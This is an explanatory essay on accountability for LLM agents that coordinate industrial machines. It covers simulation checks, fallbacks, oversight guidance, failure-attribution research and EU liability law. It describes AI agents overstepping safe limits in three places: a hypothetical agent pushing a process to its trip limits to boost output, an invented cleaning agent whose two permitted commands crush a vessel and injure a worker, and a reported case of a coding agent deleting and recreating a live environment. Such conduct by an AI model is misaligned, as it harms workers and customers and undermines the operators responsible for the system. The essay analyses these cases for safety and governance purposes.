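Checking a command in a simulation can catch some errors that fixed limits miss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) designed such a check in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, for lines that unwind a long sheet of film, print on it or coat it, and wind it up again. Language-model agents propose new settings for the controller that regulates the film's tension, which can wrinkle or damage the film if it is wrong. The agents don't assign work to machines, so this is not a coordinating system, but a coordinating system could use the same kind of check.

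Every proposed setting must pass three tests in the simulation. The commands to the motors must stay within limits on their size and rate of change. Performance must be better than with the current setting. It must also remain acceptable if the simulation's physical values, such as friction, are somewhat wrong. If a proposal fails any test, the agent must revise it.

To test how well this works with a poor simulation, the team used values that were 8% to 50% off. The first controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons in this simulation but 2.36 newtons on the "real" line, about six times as much. After two rounds of approved changes, the error on the line fell to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional predictive controller. So a controller that does well in simulation can perform badly in use, but measurements from the line can help correct it.

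The "real" line was also a simulation, though, and Li and colleagues leave tests on physical equipment to future work. Both simulations used the same equations, which assume that the film never slips on the rollers. If the film did slip on a factory line, the check could approve a setting that made the slipping worse.

### Safety systems and simpler control

An independent safety system can limit the harm when the other checks fail, as long as the agent cannot alter or bypass it. It must also be needed only rarely. Suppose an automatic trip fails to act one time in a hundred. If the process reaches the trip's limit once in ten years, the trip fails when needed about once in 1,000 years. If the agent pushes the process to that limit every month to increase output, the trip fails about once in eight years. Engineers should therefore investigate every trip the agent causes, even if the trip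 worked and nobody was hurt.

A fallback keeps the plant running, or stops it in an orderly way, when the coordinating system fails. In the milling hall, the old fixed scheduler could take over the assignments. If the scheduler lacked reliable data, each machine could finish its current part and wait.

Something other than the agent has to trigger this change. Engineers often use a watchdog timer, which acts when a regular signal from the software stops arriving. But the Siemens orchestrator that got stuck in a loop was still running and would probably have kept sending the signal, so the fallback also needs a rule based on results, such as switching over when an order takes five times as long as usual.

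The scheduler also needs the location of every part, so the plant has to keep that information outside the agent. If the company buys a seventh mill, engineers must update the old scheduler's rules as well as the agent's instructions, or the fallback will gradually stop matching the machines in the hall. Regular switches to the fallback would expose such gaps and give the operators some practice. Output would probably fall during these tests, because a fixed scheduler cannot work around an unexpected fault the way an agent sometimes can.

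### What the 2025 guidance asks for

The guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published in December 2025 contains parts of both strategies. It is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, but much of it would apply to any automated plant.

The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends teaching them the basics of AI while keeping up their operating skills. They should know how to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and what to do if the output is wrong. The guidance also recommends that companies write procedures for this and ask for AI systems that document how they reach decisions.

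The guidance says companies should involve operators and engineers in critical actions. It advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. When AI changes the control logic, companies should use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person intervenes. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

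For oversight, companies should keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, and record the inputs and outputs. The logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Companies should also define safe operating limits and find out what share of the system's alarms are false.

The advice on failsafes is that an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. Plants should set thresholds for returning to conventional control and work out how to bypass or replace the AI. They should then add the new kinds of failure that AI introduces to their existing safety and incident plans.

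The guidance lists maintaining human training as one of the benefits of keeping a person in the loop. But this benefit depends on the person doing the work that a takeover would require, rather than just approving the system's assignments. The guidance also doesn't specify how often operators should practise or how well they should perform, so two companies could both follow it and have very differently prepared crews.

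Later guidance deals more directly with agents. In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Australian Signals Directorate were among those that advised starting agents on lower-risk tasks and building in security controls from the start, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October, NIST, CISA and the NSA set out ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

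### When manual practice pays

A company can compare the cost of manual practice with the losses it prevents. Practice pays when

V × h < r × Δq × L

Here V is how much more automatic control earns per hour than manual control, h is the number of practice hours a year, r is the number of takeovers a year, Δq is how much practice reduces the chance that a takeover fails, and L is the loss from each failure.

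Suppose automatic control is worth $500 an hour and operators practise for 100 hours a year, about two hours a week. The plant has four takeovers a year, and practice cuts the chance of failure by five percentage points. The table shows how the answer changes with the other figures, all invented.

| Case | Yearly cost of practice | Yearly loss avoided | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs $1 million | $50,000 | 4 × 0.05 × $1 million = $200,000 | Yes |
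| Each failure costs $100,000 | $50,000 | 4 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $20,000 | No |
| Each failure costs $1 million, but there is one takeover every two years | $50,000 | 0.5 × 0.05 × $1 million = $25,000 | No |

With four takeovers a year, the full practice programme breaks even at a loss of $250,000 per failure. If a company redesigned the plant with an automatic safe stop that reduced the loss per failure from $1 million to $100,000, the programme would no longer pay for itself.

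A shorter programme might still pay for itself, because the first hours of practice probably help most. Suppose the first 25 hours provide four of the five percentage points. They cost $12,500 and, even at a loss of $100,000 per failure, save $16,000. The other 75 hours cost $37,500 and save only $4,000. A simulator also changes the calculation, because automatic control stays on during practice. If the operator's time costs $60 an hour, 100 hours cost $6,000, plus the price of the simulator. Even if simulator practice were only half as effective, it would prevent $10,000 in losses a year.

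A more reliable coordinating system makes practice harder to justify, as the last row of the table shows. But operators who almost never take over get little practice from real events, so training might help them more. With one takeover every two years and a loss of $1 million, the programme covers its cost if it cuts the chance of failure by ten percentage points instead of five.

Δq is the hardest figure to estimate. Frank and Kluge's experiments measured mistakes in a start-up, and a mistake doesn't always lead to a failure. Practising on a live plant can also cause accidents. If it caused one $1 million failure every 20 years, that would add $50,000 a year to the cost of the programme in the first row, but the programme would still save more than it cost.

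The formula gives the right answer for society only if L includes everyone's losses. Suppose each failure costs $1 million, but $800,000 of that falls on injured workers, neighbours and customers. The company counts only its own $200,000, so by its count practice saves $40,000 a year and costs $50,000. Unless the law requires the practice or makes the company pay for the harm, the company can save $10,000 a year by cancelling the programme, which would cost other people an average of $160,000 more a year.

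## Who is answerable when the coordinating system errs

If a company cuts safety spending and somebody gets hurt, it may have to answer for the accident, but it is rarely the only party that could be held responsible. Decisions by several people, often at different companies, usually contribute to a coordinating system's mistake.

### Two permitted commands

In an invented example, a food factory cleans a steel vessel with steam between batches, and a coordinating agent runs the cleaning. The vessel is full of steam and the agent is behind schedule. It orders the vessel's controller to close the vent valve, because the next batch needs a sealed vessel. It then orders a separate cleaning unit to start the cold rinse, which will cool the vessel sooner.

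Both commands are routine and within the agent's permissions. But the cold water condenses the steam into liquid, which takes up less than a thousandth of the space, and no air can flow in because the vent is closed. The pressure of the outside air crushes the vessel. A pipe tears loose and breaks a worker's arm.

The safety system protects the vessel only against high pressure, so it did not act. The operator had 40 seconds between the second command and the collapse. The summary screen showed "Vessel 2: cleaning, back on schedule", and the vent valve's position was on another page.

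The question of who was responsible can be about cause, duty, explanation, blame or liability. The causes of the accident are a matter of fact, and include the agent's two commands and the lack of a valve to let air in. A duty exists before anything goes wrong, such as an engineer's duty to check which commands are dangerous together. After the accident, somebody owes the injured worker an explanation. Blame normally requires that a person knew, or should have known, of the danger and could have acted differently. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

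The same person need not be responsible in every sense. The agent helped to cause the accident, but punishing it would achieve nothing. The factory manager may owe the worker an explanation without deserving any blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968. Hart also included capacity, roughly a person's ability to understand and control their own conduct.

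At least five people or companies could have to answer for the crushed vessel.

| Candidate | What they did | What they could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not stop the rinse | That cleaning was under way, but not, from the summary, that the vent was closed |
| Engineer | Permitted both commands, with no interlock between them | That cold water can crush a closed vessel full of steam |
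| Plant owner | Put the agent into service and did not install a vacuum relief valve, which lets air in | That the agent would sometimes choose badly |
| Integrator | Connected the vessel and the cleaning unit, and designed the summary screen | What the screen left out |
| Model developer | Sold a general-purpose language model | That the model makes planning errors, but not that it would run this vessel |

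Small changes to the story would change who deserves blame. If the engineer had asked for a vacuum relief valve and the owner had refused to pay for it, most people would blame the owner more and the engineer less, although the physical causes would be the same.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

It may seem obvious that at least one of the five must be to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. The argument has five premises:

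1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
2. The people who build learning machines cannot fully inspect or predict what the machines will do.
3. Machines that learn during use are bound to make mistakes, because they learn by trial and error.
4. People cannot supervise some of these machines, which have more information than the operator or act too fast.
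5. Society cannot do without such machines.

If all five are true, more and more harm will occur that nobody had enough control to be responsible for. One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and sends the lifts where it predicts passengers will be. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The program resembles a coordinating system because it assigns machines to jobs and adapts to the results.

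The premise about control is reasonable, but it leaves open how precisely a person must foresee the harm. People often deserve blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular accident, as when a driver speeds past a school without knowing which child will step into the road. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, but treats this as a separate point. Matthias also thinks statistics about a machine's reliability do not settle who is responsible for a particular error.

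In the factory, foreseeable risk is enough to make the engineer answerable. The engineer did not have to predict what the agent would do that afternoon, only to know that nobody should rinse a closed vessel full of steam with cold water, whether a person or an AI gives the command. Matthias's argument is more persuasive when no competent engineer would have thought of the dangerous combination.

The premises about learning only partly fit coordinating agents, because Matthias was thinking of machines that keep changing their own programs during use. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs a plant, so engineers can test the same model that will give the commands. They still cannot predict its choices from those parameters, and each new line in the event log may lead to a different choice.

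But if mistakes are unavoidable, the people who put the machine into service can know that too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be to blame for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that its behaviour is not predictable enough. They consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less power over such decisions. In the factory, the objection therefore applies more to the owner than to the model developer. Even so, using a risky system is not always wrong. If the owner had tested the agent thoroughly and it had a better safety record than the crews before it, using it could have been the right decision despite the accident.

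The premise about supervision covers cases where supervision is impossible in principle and cases where it is too expensive. Cases of the second kind give weaker support for a gap in responsibility, because somebody decided to save the money. The operator had only 40 seconds because the agent sent its second command without waiting. The owner could have required approval for any command to a vessel under steam and accepted slower cleaning.

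The claim that society has no alternative is true for some tasks but not others. Matthias mentions planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, which simple programs cannot handle. Factories have long cleaned vessels with fixed sequences, so this factory could have done the same without the agent.

Even if no individual had enough knowledge or control, an organisation might have. Suppose the engineer who wrote the agent's permissions knew little about steam, while the vessel's designer understood the danger but had never heard of the agent. Neither might deserve much blame, but the company employed both and never had them share what they knew. Such cases are known as the problem of many hands, a term more than two decades older than Matthias's paper, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations can create these gaps without any AI. Holding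 the company responsible solves part of the problem, because the company can explain, apologise, pay and change its procedures, but the cost may fall on shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision.

Another reply accepts that nobody will be to blame for some accidents. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would treat AI the same way if its use reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible and makes failures as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges but nobody yet agrees on what it means for AI, and they do not want engineers alone to decide. Their objection seems right for unusual failures of an agent, but the crushed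 vessel involved a hazard that engineers already understood.

### Four gaps and two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide Matthias's problem into four gaps. The one Matthias described is a culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they and the system did. For example, the operator might be unable to tell the injured worker why the rinse began.

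A public accountability gap is a similar problem in bodies that owe the public an explanation. It could arise if a city waterworks owned the vessel and only a private contractor understood the software. An active responsibility gap exists before any accident, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, the screen's designer may have thought only about making it easy to read, not about what an operator would need in an emergency.

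A measure that closes one gap may not close another. If an insurer pays the worker, the worker still has no explanation, and the integrator may have little reason to redesign the screen. An agent that explained its decisions perfectly could help investigators a week later, but the operator would still have had only 40 seconds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against relying on explainable AI or new liability rules alone.

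One proposal is to design systems for meaningful human control, an idea that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The people, machines and rules together must meet two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018, but a person does not have to steer every action.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant people's reasons and to the relevant facts. The factory failed this condition because it responded to the production schedule but not to the need to keep workers safe. The AI does not have to contain the values itself. An interlock that blocks the cold rinse while the vent is closed would make the factory respond to the need for safety, even if the AI had no information about the danger.

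Tracing requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that they may have to answer for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. If one engineer understands the agent and another understands steam, the factory may fail this condition even though its staff together have all the necessary knowledge.

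Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to a road accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and the authorities probably share the blame and owe the public an explanation.

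The conditions help identify people whom a narrow inquiry would overlook, but they do not specify how much knowledge is enough. A company could send one operator on a two-day course, name that person as responsible for the agent and say it had met the tracing condition, which would make the operator easy to blame after an accident.

### The moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, the person protects the technology, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

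One of Elish's main cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which involved conventional automation, not AI. At about 4:00, two maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit while trying to clear a blockage in a water-purifying system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Staff had also left valves on the backup water supply closed after a test two days earlier.

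No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish notes that no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

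The operators clearly helped to cause the accident, and Elish does not dispute this. Whether they became a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had, how much of the blame they took, and whether others with at least as much control escaped blame.

The operators had limited control because they could keep the pumps running but had misleading information about whether they should. Well before that night, designers had left out a direct reading of the water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked equipment. According to Elish, managers also had workers test the valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

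Much of the blame nevertheless went to the people at the plant. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press article on the regulator's report began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The presidential commission wrote that without "human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

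However, the same commission also made the case against the managers and designers, describing systemic problems and recommending more attention to how people and control systems work together. The crumple zone therefore fits the early press coverage better than the official inquiry as a whole. Elish's examples also show what newspapers printed, but not how readers divided the blame. To measure that, researchers would have to describe the same accident to people, vary how much control the human and the machine had, and compare their judgements.

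The claim that blaming the operators protects the technology fits the accident less well. Elish herself writes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, so any protection was incomplete.

The factory operator is in a weaker position than the operators at Three Mile Island, who switched off a safety system. Reporting that "the operator failed to stop the rinse" would be accurate but would leave out the 40 seconds, the hidden valve position and the permissions. Keeping a person in the loop can thus give a company someone to blame without giving it much protection against accidents.

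### Why the cause is hard to trace

Investigators need to know what the system did before anyone can divide the blame. This is difficult when several agents exchange instructions, because one agent may reason correctly from another's mistake. Research on tracing such mistakes mostly uses office tasks, such as finding information on the web, rather than industrial machines.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents and looked for the decisive error in each. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

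Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. When the researchers had language models do the same job, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%.

The crushed vessel shows a weakness in the definition. The vessel would have survived if the first command had left the vent open or if the second had not let in cold water. Both commands therefore pass the test, and the rule picks the closing of the vent only because it came first. It is also unclear whether either command was a mistake, since each would have been harmless without the other.

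Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later agent has the job of checking for errors and could still have prevented the failure, the decisive step is the one where it missed the chance. This makes sense for improving software, because it shows developers which check to repair. If an accident inquiry applied the same rule to people, it would move the fault from the agent to the operator who had 40 seconds to notice, provided the accident was still preventable in that time.

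Chen and colleagues also tested how much the contents of the log matter, using 220 failed runs. With only the agents' outputs and no information about the system's set-up, their main method found the responsible agent in 54% of cases and the exact step in 17%. With complete logs, it found the agent in 66% and the step in 30%. When the method could also rerun parts of the task to check possible causes, it found the step in 33%.

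Some of these misses may be reasonable answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Language models that were asked several times found many of the same explanations as the experts. The paper concludes that the models are better at identifying the cause of a failure than earlier results suggested.

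When a failure has several plausible explanations, a developer can work on fixing each one, but an injured worker may struggle to establish who is responsible, because two honest experts might attribute the failure to different agents and so to different suppliers.

More recent work has improved the methods, but finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) follows how errors spread from one agent to the next. Of the methods it compares on Zhang and colleagues' logs, its own finds the exact step most accurately, though it does worse at finding the agent on some longer runs.

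Researchers have also created failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. This avoids much of the disagreement over what caused a failure, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer. An inserted error also differs from the factory accident, where two ordinary commands became dangerous in combination.

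All these methods identify a piece of software or a step in its work. To find out who is answerable, investigators must also learn who gave the agent that job, who approved its permissions and who was supposed to check it.

### What a log must record

Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the 184 earlier cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. The researchers' own logs contain the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design. For each step, they also include everything the agent received, what it produced, and each tool call with its inputs, result and status.

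A plant needs more than this, because machines and people also act. The table lists records that would help explain the crushed vessel, including some that are not on Chen and colleagues' list.

| Record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Permissions and instructions, with their authors and dates | Who allowed the two commands, and whether anyone had considered them together |
| Everything the agent received before each command | Whether it had the information that the vessel was full of steam |
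| Every command, with its time, its sender and the machine's reply | Which agent closed the vent, and when the rinse began |
| Readings from sensors that do not depend on the agent | Whether the vent really closed, and how fast the pressure fell |
| The operator's screen, alarms and actions | What the operator could see during the 40 seconds |
| Versions and settings of the model and other software | Which system to use when repeating the events in a simulator |

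The records need a common clock. If the cleaning unit's clock is 30 seconds slow, the log could show the commands in the wrong order. A single rerun may not reproduce the events, since a language model may act differently the second time. Investigators could run the same situation a hundred times to see how often the agent closes the vent before the rinse. A high rate would suggest that ordinary testing should have found the problem.

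The agent's written reasons also belong in the log, but only as evidence of what it wrote, not of how it reached the decision.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

Two accounts of an event at Amazon differ over its cause. The event involved computing infrastructure, not an industrial plant, and the reports do not describe an agent that coordinated other machines.

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by GeekWire. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

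Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI a "coincidence".

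The accounts also differ on a second incident. The Decoder reports that several employees said it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides could be right about the facts of the December outage. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and a person may have given it access it should not have had. Either could be decisive by Zhang and colleagues' test, because the outage would probably not have happened if the agent had chosen a smaller change or had lacked the access. The label "user error" mainly reflects Amazon's view of who should have prevented the outage, so it doesn't show that the AI's choice was irrelevant.

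That view has some merit, because engineers who set access controls, unlike the factory operator, can do so in advance and without time pressure. They therefore fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. But after the outage, Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems. This suggests that the company could have prevented the outage with a better procedure, and that the error was not only an individual's.

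Both accounts come from people with reasons to favour them. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous employees. Amazon also employed the staff, owned the system and developed the tool, so outsiders depend on it for most of the evidence. According to The Decoder, the company wrote an internal review of the outage.

Internal documents can also change. Fortune (2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as one factor in later, separate incidents at Amazon. CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI was not the cause, so the deletion may have been a correction. A plant can make such changes easier to judge by keeping every version of an accident report, with each editor's name and reason for the edit.

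## Who is liable in law

A court with a complete record of the two commands would still have to decide who pays for the worker's broken arm. Legal liability often differs from blame, because some laws make a company pay even if it took all reasonable care, and others protect a careless company from lawsuits.

The result depends on the country and, in Europe, on when the suppliers sold the agent, because several European rules are changing.

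| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover products first sold or used after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in certain listed uses, such as water supply |
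| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery must apply |

### The worker's claim in the EU

If the factory is in the EU and bought a newly released agent in 2027, the worker's best claim would probably come under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product whether or not they were careless. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that customers reach over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Products that reached the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive, which also imposes liability without fault but lacks the new rules on evidence.

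A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect it and whether it can keep learning after the sale. According to a recital, an explanatory note that precedes the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A supplier therefore could not escape liability just by showing that nobody had predicted the agent's commands.

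The integrator is the most likely defendant. If it sold the agent, the connections and the operator's screen as one cleaning system, it is the manufacturer of that system. A court could well find a system defective if it can let cold water into a closed vessel full of steam.

If the integrator only connected other companies' products, the worker would have to show that the integrator substantially modified one of them. Anyone who does this outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the hazard, add a new one or raise the risk. Replacing a fixed cleaning sequence with an agent that chooses the order of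 the steps might meet this test. The integrator could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes had not affected.

The model developer, as the supplier of a component, is liable if the component was defective and made the whole system defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the system's design or the integrator's instructions. In this case, it would argue that the defect was the missing interlock. This seems a strong defence, because each command was harmless on its own and the developer had no information about the vessel. The developer is also not liable if it supplied a free, open-source model outside any commercial activity. An integrator that built such a model into a commercial product would be liable for the model's defects too.

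The vessel's manufacturer could be liable for selling it without a vacuum relief valve. If the vessel is old, the 1985 directive applies, and the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

The factory is normally a user, not a manufacturer. But a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a factory whose engineers built the agent from a general-purpose model could be liable under the Directive. National accident insurance might still protect the factory. In Germany, for example, statutory insurance pays for workplace injuries, and employees can generally sue their employer only if it caused the injury intentionally. The Directive does not affect social security schemes, but it bars national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability towards the injured person. Courts may have to decide which rule prevails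 when the employer built the product.

The operator and the engineer are employees, so neither is liable under the Directive. The operator's failure to stop the rinse would not reduce what the suppliers owe, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. A recital gives a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of behaviour that manufacturers should foresee. In this respect, EU product law works against the moral crumple zone. A court could reduce the compensation only if the injured worker was at fault, for instance by entering a closed-off area.

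The worker could claim for medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, pain and suffering. The factory could not claim for the crushed vessel or the lost production, because only people can claim under the Directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The factory would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

### What the worker has to prove

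The worker must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which would be hard without the logs. Once the worker has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, in an understandable form if necessary. If the supplier fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the worker shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

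If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its role in the accident, is likely. A recital lists machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof difficult, and adds that the worker does not have to explain how the AI system works. This rule could be decisive in many cases about coordinating systems, since even experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. The supplier may try to rebut each of these presumptions.

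The duty to disclose applies only to the defendant, but the factory may hold the most useful records, such as the agent's permissions and what the operator's screen showed. If the worker sues only the integrator, national law determines whether the factory has to hand them over.

If both the integrator and the model developer are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either, and so does not have to find out exactly how much each contributed. Suppose the damages are €90,000 and the integrator is responsible for two-thirds. The worker could collect the full €90,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover €60,000 from the integrator. If the integrator is bankrupt, the developer bears that loss instead of the worker.

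Updates extend a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software within its control. A vendor that installs a new version of the model therefore remains liable for faults in that version. An update that amounts to a substantial modification can also bring an older agent under the new rules. The worker has three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

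The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a person or company was at fault, including a company that only used an AI system. The Commission abandoned the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to LexisNexis, a legal information company. A claim that the factory used the agent carelessly therefore depends on national law, without the rules on evidence that the Directive would have added. In practice, this makes suppliers easier to sue than the companies that use their systems.

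### When an industrial AI system is high-risk

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes duties before any harm occurs but does not itself entitle injured people to compensation. In a lawsuit, however, a court could presume that a system is defective if it breaches the Act's safety requirements. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 14, the developer must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, so developers must also consider the risk that operators will rely on the system too much. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,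 training and authority. They must also inform workers before using the system in the workplace.

An industrial system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. It is high-risk because of the product only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product requires assessment by an independent body. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear how well this description fits a language model whose parameters stay fixed during use.

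| What the AI system does | Where the rules are | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a safety function in a machine that needs independent assessment | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Performs a safety function in pressure equipment that needs independent assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
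| Assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Only improves output, and could not endanger anyone by failing | Not high-risk as a safety component | Not applicable |

Most systems that coordinate machines do not assign work to people. But a system that also chose which operator should attend to each machine, based on records of how fast each operator worked, could become high-risk for that reason alone.

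The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. It also moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that, for high-risk AI in products covered by that part of the list, only the classification rule and a few other articles apply directly, so Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not.

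The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, describes this as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

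The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. A manufacturer would therefore have to build a machine that people can oversee, but the AI rules might not require the factory to assign a trained person to oversee it. General European workplace law still requires employers to assess risks and train their staff, but it does not contain the AI Act's specific duty to assign a trained overseer, which is the duty most relevant to whether operators remain able to intervene.

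Whether the cleaning agent was a safety component is debatable. Under the Omnibus, an AI system used only for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation is not a safety component, but a system qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The factory could argue that the agent was there to clean the vessel faster and did not malfunction, since it stayed within its permissions. A regulator could reply that choosing a dangerous order of steps is a malfunction, which seems the better reading when that order can tear a pipe loose.

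The Omnibus removed machinery, but not pressure equipment, from the direct application of the AI Act. A vessel designed for steam at more than half a bar above atmospheric pressure usually counts as pressure equipment. If the agent was a safety component of the vessel, and the vessel needed an independent assessment, the AI Act would apply directly, including the factory's duties under Article 26. If the agent was a safety component only of the cleaning unit, which is a machine, the Machinery Regulation would apply. Because a coordinating system connects different kinds of equipment, its legal classification may depend on which piece it endangers.

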